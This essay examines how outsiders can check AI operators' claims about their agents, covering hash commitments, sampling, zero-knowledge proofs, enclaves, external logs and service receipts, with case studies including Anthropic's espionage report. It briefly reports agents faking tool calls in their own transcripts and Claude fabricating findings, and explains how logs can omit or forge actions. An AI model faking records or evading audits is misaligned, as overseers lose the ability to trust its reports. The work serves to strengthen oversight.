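Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a day. Every night, a program adds a random number to the record of each action, so that nobody can identify a short record by guessing. It then computes a hash of each record, a 32-byte fingerprint that anyone with the record can recompute but that doesn't reveal the record. The program builds a hash tree by joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. The operator publishes the root and the number of records. If anyone later changes a single character in a record, the records will no longer produce that root.

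The operator then claims that 0.8% of the day's actions were irreversible, the share Anthropic reported. An auditor draws 1,000 records at random after the root is public, so the operator can't alter them first. For each one, the operator hands over the record and the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that connect it to the root. The auditor recomputes the root from these, and if it matches the public one, the record is the one the operator committed to. The other 999,000 records stay private. Proofs for larger logs are only slightly longer, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

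If the claim is right, the auditor should find about eight irreversible actions, and the count will fall between 3 and 14 about 97% of the time. If the auditor finds exactly eight, the true rate among the committed records could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 1.6%. A true rate of 4% would almost certainly produce a count above 14, but a rate of 2% would still produce 14 or fewer about one time in ten. To narrow the margin of error to a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would need to open about 30,000 records.

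The auditor can read the opened records, so they can also check the operator's labels. This method can't show that the log is complete. If the agents took another 4,000 irreversible actions that never reached the log, the true rate would be 1.2%, but every record the auditor drew would still open correctly.

Commitments add little delay, storage or expense. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agent logs that adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It posts a root to a public blockchain after every 100 events, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $23 a day for the operator above. Posting in public stops an operator from showing different roots to different people. In tests on synthetic workloads, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Each record also has its own encryption key, so an operator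 can open individual records for an auditor without exposing the rest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a root doesn't oblige the operator to keep the records or hand them over. If the operator deletes its logs after 30 days, the root remains but nobody can check any records against it. The auditor has to draw the sample before the logs are deleted, or the operator has to produce a lasting proof while it still has them.

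### Proving the whole count

A zero-knowledge proof can still be checked after the logs are deleted, and it covers every record instead of a sample. Software translates the program that computes the statistic into a large set of equations. The proof shows that the operator holds data that satisfy all the equations and match the published root. A program with more steps produces more equations, so the proof takes longer to make.

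Cryptographic proofs are most promising for counting labels, which takes only a short program, and for measuring turn length, which needs only timestamps. But a proof that a million committed labels include 8,000 marked "irreversible" doesn't show where the labels came from. To show that a particular judge model produced them, the proof must cover the judge's entire calculation for every record.

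Researchers have done this only for models much smaller than those behind AI agents. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) proved the results of MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition network, and needed a separate proof for each image. It estimates that earlier methods would have taken at least ten times as long. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), participants prove that a model's error on their private data is below a threshold. Each proof took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a small network that reads handwritten digits.

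Larger models and datasets require more computation to prove. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) estimates the total time by multiplying the time for one proof by the number of examples, and finds that memory is the tightest limit for large models. At one second per proof, covering Anthropic's 998,481 tool calls would take one machine more than 11 days, and each proof for a language model would take far longer than a second. The model's owner would also have to make the proofs, since nobody else has the weights.

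### Running the calculation in a sealed processor

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because it runs the program normally and relies on the hardware to certify which software it loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the process in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, it creates a new key to encrypt its memory. It also hashes each layer of software as that layer loads, then signs the list of hashes. Outsiders can build the same software from its public source code and check that the hashes match. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the protection holds even if someone has compromised the computer's operating system.

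To support its 73% figure for human involvement, Anthropic could load the logs, judge model, prompt and counting code into an enclave. The program would check the logs against a published root, and the hardware would sign a statement linking these inputs to the result. Outsiders could verify this reproduction without seeing the data. The published number would also have to match the signed one, which would guard against copying errors such as the miscopied rate in OpenAI's registration.

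Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links a test result to hashes of the model, test code and data in this way. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their introduction puts the cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their detailed prices don't support the second figure:

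| Where the model ran | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same type of processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The 21.7 figure is the ratio between the two runs without an enclave. Relabelling all of Anthropic's calls at the enclave price would cost about $58,000 if each were 1,000 tokens long, but many are much longer.

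Most of the overhead comes from the ordinary processor. Some newer graphics processors also have enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using them could cut the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues put the overhead with these enclaves below 5%, citing the chip manufacturer NVIDIA.

### When the auditor has secrets too

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need privacy too, not only operators. They define a privacy problem as one side requiring information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when each side requires such information from the other.

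A developer may want to hide its model's weights, design, training data and safeguards. An evaluator may want to hide its test questions, because a model that has trained on them will score too well. It may also want to hide its methods. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the official emissions test and run their pollution controls properly only during it, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could do this because it knew the test in detail. They found that most proposals for private evaluation protected only the developer. Two proposals that used zero-knowledge proofs assumed that the developer could see the whole audit.

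There are good reasons to show a developer the tests. Outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test, and a developer that knows the method can help improve it. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that giving evaluators more access would bring many of the same benefits as collaboration.

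An auditor of production statistics usually has less to keep secret, since the definition of "a human in the loop" can be public. But the auditor must hide any sessions it runs to test whether the operator logs them, because an operator that could recognise those sessions could log them perfectly and leave out others.

### Two enclave pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software called PySyft, tested mutual privacy in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as test data. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the calculation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent waiting for the machines. The evaluator could see the model's design, which a company with a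 closed model would want to hide.

In the second pilot, which used real secrets, Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI audits, test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see their prompts or the replies.

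Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in this arrangement. The model relied on some proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build needs private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

That last gap is the most serious. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the party the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than the words "cryptographic guarantee" imply.

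Both pilots ran test questions through a model, and neither analysed production logs. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, on the British government's website, describes what may be the closest precedent. Companies load information about their production algorithms onto a server, and researchers send in questions without seeing that information. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and says that evaluations increasingly aim to reflect real deployments.

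### What the proofs leave out

An operator could combine all these tools and still publish a wrong figure. The table shows which faults each check would reveal.

| Fault | Opening a random sample | Zero-knowledge proof or enclave | Independent record of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator edits a record after committing to it | Yes, if the auditor draws it | Yes | Yes, if it covers the action |
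| The operator miscounts the labels | Only if the error is large | Yes | No |
| The judge model mislabels records | Yes, within the sample | No | Rarely |
| The log contains a false record | Rarely | No | Yes, if it covers the action |
| An action never reached the log | No | No | Yes, if it covers the action |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method that reads only an agent's log can establish that every action met a policy, because the log may omit actions. For example, the agent may have sent an email that broke the rules and that nobody recorded. Its log would be identical to the complete log of a history without that email, and the signatures and hashes would be valid in both cases. The same reasoning applies to a rate such as 0.8%.

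Zhao invents a teaching example in which a log lists three emails and passes every cryptographic check, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own harness kept. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

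False records are a practical concern too. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A cryptographic commitment made afterwards would have preserved the fake calls.

An enclave also doesn't stop an operator from publishing only the signed result it likes best. Schnabl and colleagues' design posts results to a public log. If the enclave posted every result automatically, readers could at least see how many times the operator had tried.

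### Records that the operator doesn't write

The best remedy for missing records is to have a third party keep a second set. If the third party only stores the operator's hashes, it can expose later changes but not actions the operator left out. To catch omissions, it has to see the actions themselves, for example by running the gateway that all outgoing email passes through. In Zhao's example, another team at the same firm runs the gateway. This may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but an outside reader has less reason to consider that team independent.

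Certificate Transparency, a successful system in website security, records the certificates that identify websites in public logs that anyone can add to and that can't be rewritten without detection. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so issuers have a strong reason to record them. Agent actions would need a similar rule. For example, a payment service could refuse any request without proof that it is in a log.

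The services that an agent calls could also issue receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the service signs a record of each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and puts it in a public log. The owner may well be the operator's customer. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, not counting the time needed to send it to a real public log.

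Figuera says no services have adopted the system and that they currently have little reason to. Receipts also don't cover anything an agent does without calling an outside service, such as deleting a local file. A service could collude with the operator, and whoever runs the public log could return only ten receipts when there are twenty.

But a few receipts could reveal a large gap. In the earlier example, a third of the irreversible actions never reached the operator's log. Suppose every irreversible action had produced a receipt, and customers gave an auditor ten of these receipts, chosen at random. The chance that all ten actions would appear in the committed records is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. This works only if the operator can't tell which customers will hand over their receipts. Otherwise, it could log those customers' actions in full and leave out other customers' actions.

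## How far should a reader trust a figure nobody can repeat?

Without receipts from the services that agents call, a reader usually has only the operator's figure and some idea of how the operator produced it. How much the figure should change the reader's mind depends largely on how much choice the operator had in producing it.

### One instrument or the best of three

Suppose a reader thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be low or high. The operator has one fixed instrument. It gives the result "low" with probability 0.9 if the rate is low, and with probability 0.2 if the rate is high. When the operator publishes "low", Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives the reader's new belief that the rate is low:

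(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Suppose the operator has three independent instruments, such as three judge prompts, and publishes whichever result it likes best. The chance that at least one gives "low" is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if the rate is low, and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 if it is high. A published "low" then raises the reader's belief that the rate is low to only 67%. An operator that can always find a favourable instrument will publish "low" whether the rate is low or high, so the published result tells the reader nothing about the rate.

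| Instruments to choose from | Chance of a "low" if the rate is low | Chance of a "low" if the rate is high | Reader's belief after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The effect is smaller than this with real instruments, because judges that read the same logs tend to agree. If three judges always agreed, the choice between them wouldn't matter and the reader could go back to 82%. But the choices multiply quickly, and three judge prompts, two units of measurement and two ways of filtering out test traffic already make 12 combinations.

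The operator could avoid the loss by publishing all three results. Three "low" results would raise the reader's belief to 99% and two would raise it to 72%, but just one "low" result would lower it to 7%. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell these cases apart.

This difference can affect what a reader should do. If a customer would lose four times as much by trusting a bad agent as it would gain by trusting a good one, it needs to be at least 80% sure the agent is good. The fixed instrument provides just about that much confidence, but the best of three provides much less.

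### What this costs careful operators

Readers usually don't know how an operator chose its instrument. If half of all operators use one fixed instrument and the other half pick the best of three, a reader can be 73% confident that a published "low" is correct. That underrates the operators with a fixed instrument, whose results warrant 82% confidence, and overrates the selective ones, whose results warrant 67%.

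Being careful also puts an operator at a disadvantage. If the failure rate is low, a careful operator has a 10% chance of getting "high" and having to publish it, compared with 0.1% for a selective operator. An operator that stops being careful therefore gets the same trust from readers with almost no risk of a bad headline. As more operators do this, readers have reason to trust everyone's figures less, and a careful operator may reasonably decide to publish nothing. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used-car markets in which buyers can't spot the bad cars and so pay less for all of them.

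Careful operators need a way to show that they are careful, one that would put selective operators at a disadvantage if they copied it. Registering a single instrument in advance does this, because it removes only a freedom that careful operators weren't going to use. OpenAI's registration for GPT-5.4 had this effect, since it let readers see that the primary hypothesis had failed.

### Two cases in which the data could not be produced

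The calculation so far assumes that the operator ran its instrument on real logs. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator would publish "low" without looking at any logs, even the fixed instrument supports a belief of only 76%. Two well-known cases show why that chance isn't zero.

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in patients with COVID-19, based on hospital records held by a company called Surgisphere. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*, the study suggested that the drug had no benefit and might do harm, and the World Health Organization put trials of it on hold. Nine days later, the WHO announced that the trials would resume, the South China Morning Post reported.

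After critics questioned the data, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel commissioned an independent review with the consent of their co-author Sapan Desai, Surgisphere's founder. The reviewers were to find out where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and replicate the analyses. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, saying that this would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

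A second paper based on Surgisphere's data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted by its authors on similar grounds. They had not all had access to the raw data, and no third-party auditor could get it, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020).

Surgisphere's explanation sounds much like those honest operators give. *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*, from Research Professional News, reports that before the retractions the company had cited its data use agreements and promised an independent audit. Client contracts are a good reason not to publish hospital records, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from reviewers who had offered to work in private. Without that review, nobody could show that the database was what the company claimed. However, the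 retraction notice does not describe the data as fabricated, and a refused audit can't prove that they were.

The second case, which concerns AI directly, is a November 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student about the effects of introducing an AI tool in the laboratory of an unnamed company with over 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents, The Decoder reported. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

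MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It described this as a way to limit the effects of misconduct. But student privacy laws and its own policy kept it from disclosing what its review had found, so outsiders can check neither the paper nor MIT's conclusion about it.

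The university's verdict is still much easier to believe, because a university doesn't gain much by disowning a famous paper by one of its own students. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, also said publicly that they had no confidence in the data.

### The dispute over an espionage campaign

A figure can also be impossible to check even if nobody has shown it to be wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group that the company believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of successes. Anthropic stated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" independently. The company said it based this figure on an analysis of the campaign's tempo, request volumes and activity patterns,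 but did not explain how it got from these to a percentage.

Anthropic leaves it unclear what the 80 to 90% is a share of. Its full report applies the figure to tactical work, while its shorter post of the same title applies it to "the campaign". The report also gives the time spent on two stages of the attack. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the AI's share was between about 86% and 99% in both stages.

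Including the preparation would lower Claude's share of the work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

Many security researchers wanted more evidence. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators who report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they used, so that others can search their own systems for the same attack. Anthropic's report had none, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of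 Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up", while others accused the company of overstating what had happened.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to publish them. He also played down the operation's autonomy, saying that people reviewed Claude's work between stages and that the operation was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic. Sharing the indicators is a reasonable defence against the charge of invention, because the recipients could have checked them against their own records. The defence would be stronger if a recipient had said publicly what it found.

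Even a full set of indicators would not have been enough to verify the percentage. They could confirm that an attack took place and perhaps who was behind it, but the division of labour between Claude and its users is visible mainly in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked for evidence that would have helped more, including prompts, failures and how often humans had to intervene.

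The one definite error was in the shorter post, which originally said that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and noted the change at the foot of the page. The first version exaggerated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. The open correction reflects well on Anthropic, but staff could easily check this claim against the full report, which gives the lower speed. Nobody outside the company could have caught a similar error in the 80 to 90% figure.

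A reader should treat a figure differently depending on whether it is fabricated, mistaken or impossible to check. If an author invented the data, nothing in the paper is evidence. If the author made an error, the rest of the paper may be sound once someone corrects the error. A figure that nobody can check, such as the espionage percentage, may be perfectly accurate, and the reader should believe it to the extent that the source's method and incentives justify.

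### What makes a closed figure more believable

The reader can ask whether a result hurts the operator that published it, because bad news is most convincing from an operator that would have hidden it if it could. An operator that publishes the most favorable result from three instruments will publish "high" only when all three give "high". With the probabilities used earlier, the reader should then be 99.8% sure that the failure rate is high, compared with 89% for a "high" from an operator with one fixed instrument.

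It isn't always clear what counts as bad news, however. The espionage report showed that attackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards and that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. But it also advertised Claude's capabilities, and one security consultant, quoted by The Stack, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". An operator could also admit to a small failure to seem frank about a larger one.

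Forecasts also help, though less if the operator scores them itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The best forecasts concern something another party can count. An operator could predict what share of a customer's support requests its agent will leave unresolved next month, and the customer could check the result against its own records. The prediction also has to be narrow, because "below 5%" is easy to get right if the share has been around 1% all year.

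A reader can do this calculation only if the instrument's error rates are published. In the example, the instrument reports "low" with probability 0.9 when the rate is low and 0.2 when it is high. If it reported "low" 60% of the time when the rate was high, the same published result would support only a 60% belief that the rate is low, rather than 82%. A reader who doesn't know the error rates can't tell which of these beliefs the result supports.

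Agreement between two sources can be stronger evidence than any of these. If a second party with its own fixed instrument and its own data also gets "low", the reader's belief rises to 95%. If the second party is a critic who tried three instruments hoping to find "high" and got "low" every time, the critic's result alone justifies 99% belief. The matching login credentials in the Hugging Face case are evidence of this kind, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had little reason to support each other's story. Agreement is much less informative when the sources share data. OpenAI's test of public chats doesn't count as agreement between two sources, because OpenAI produced both sets of rates.

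Anthropic's later reporting makes this kind of comparison somewhat easier. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a section for indicators of compromise in its account of a suspected Russian espionage group, and cites a July report by Microsoft on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Microsoft's report can support the claim that attackers used this method, but not Anthropic's account of how much of the work Claude did.

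Readers shouldn't expect separate measurements to agree closely, even when nothing is secret. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and some of the organisations had used different settings. But these were mostly public tests, and two operators that measure their own agents with their own judges would presumably agree less often.

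### How readers and officials treat developers' own results

There is little evidence from 2026 on how people weigh a developer's own figures. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists between February and April. All the policy specialists raised the question of who had reported a result and whether they were independent of the developer. The interviews show that these specialists want to know the source, but not how much they would discount a figure that came from the developer.

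Readers have some reason to be cautious about such figures. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The developers reported none of the basic settings another team would need to rerun the test, and the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them. Results that only the developer had reported were more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

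Officials sometimes have to act before anyone can check a claim. Thirteen days after the espionage report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about it. The committee's letter relied on the company's report to describe the campaign, but attributed the account with the words "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) records that Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared in December. Calling a witness seems a sensible response to such a claim because members can ask about the evidence in public, but testimony by the company's own employee is still the company's account.

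### Matching the wording to the evidence

The committee's "according to" is the right wording for a figure with nothing else behind it. A scale of such wordings can start from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that randomly give some people access to AI and compare their results with other people's. It has four levels of openness:

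1. Disclosure: the researchers state what they did.
2. Sharing: they deposit their data, code and materials where others can use them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the disclosures and deposits are complete and that the code produces the reported results.
4. Repeatability: independent teams reproduce the result, test its robustness or replicate it on new data.

Claims should be stronger at higher levels, and a study that reaches only the first warrants caution. In one of the guidelines' examples, researchers study a company's proprietary data and can't share it, which limits how strong their claims can be. In another, a team runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result, which is the best-of-three problem again. The guidelines were written for trials, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

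The levels need some adjustment for closed logs. An operator that can't share its data may still let an auditor verify a figure in confidence, so verification can't depend on sharing. The wording should also make clear who produced the figure, which is one of the four things that Evaluation Cards display for each benchmark result. The cards themselves give no grades. Together the two sources suggest a scale like this:

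| Level | Evidence behind the figure | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The operator gives a number but no method that a reader could assess | "Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work." |
| Disclosed | The operator also publishes its definitions, denominator, instrument and error rates | "Anthropic's judge model labelled 73% of the sampled calls as having a human in the loop." |
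| Verified | An outsider with access to the logs has recalculated the figure and relabelled a sample | "An independent auditor confirmed the 73% from Anthropic's logs." |
| Robust | An outsider has also tried other reasonable definitions, filters and judges on the same logs | "The share was between 65% and 75%, depending on the definition." |
| Independently replicated | A separate team has found a similar result in other logs | "In two companies' logs, about three calls in four had a human in the loop." |

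The last three sentences are invented, because no outsider is known to have done what they describe for the 73% figure. Even calling the figure "disclosed" is slightly generous, since Anthropic's February post doesn't name the version of the judge model. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels could add detail to the "verified" row by showing how much the auditor could see.

Claims in the same study can deserve different levels of trust. For example, the public SWE-chat sessions support Anthropic's finding that most Claude Code turns are short and a few are very long, but not its exact median.

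A figure can also meet the test in the bottom row of the table without meeting the ones above it. A second company might find the same share of human involvement even if nobody had checked Anthropic's logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that reproducibility, robustness and replicability are almost uncorrelated. In the same fields, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% came close to the original estimate, and effects in replications were typically less than half as large as the originals. A reader who fully trusted every figure with open data would therefore often be wrong too.

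A figure needs to be reported with its scope, whatever its level. The guidelines suggest stating the population, task, comparison and period, and adding that any wider claim requires more evidence. "AI agents have a human in the loop 73% of the time" would be too strong even if an auditor had confirmed the number, because the sample came from one company's API and consisted of tool calls rather than agents.
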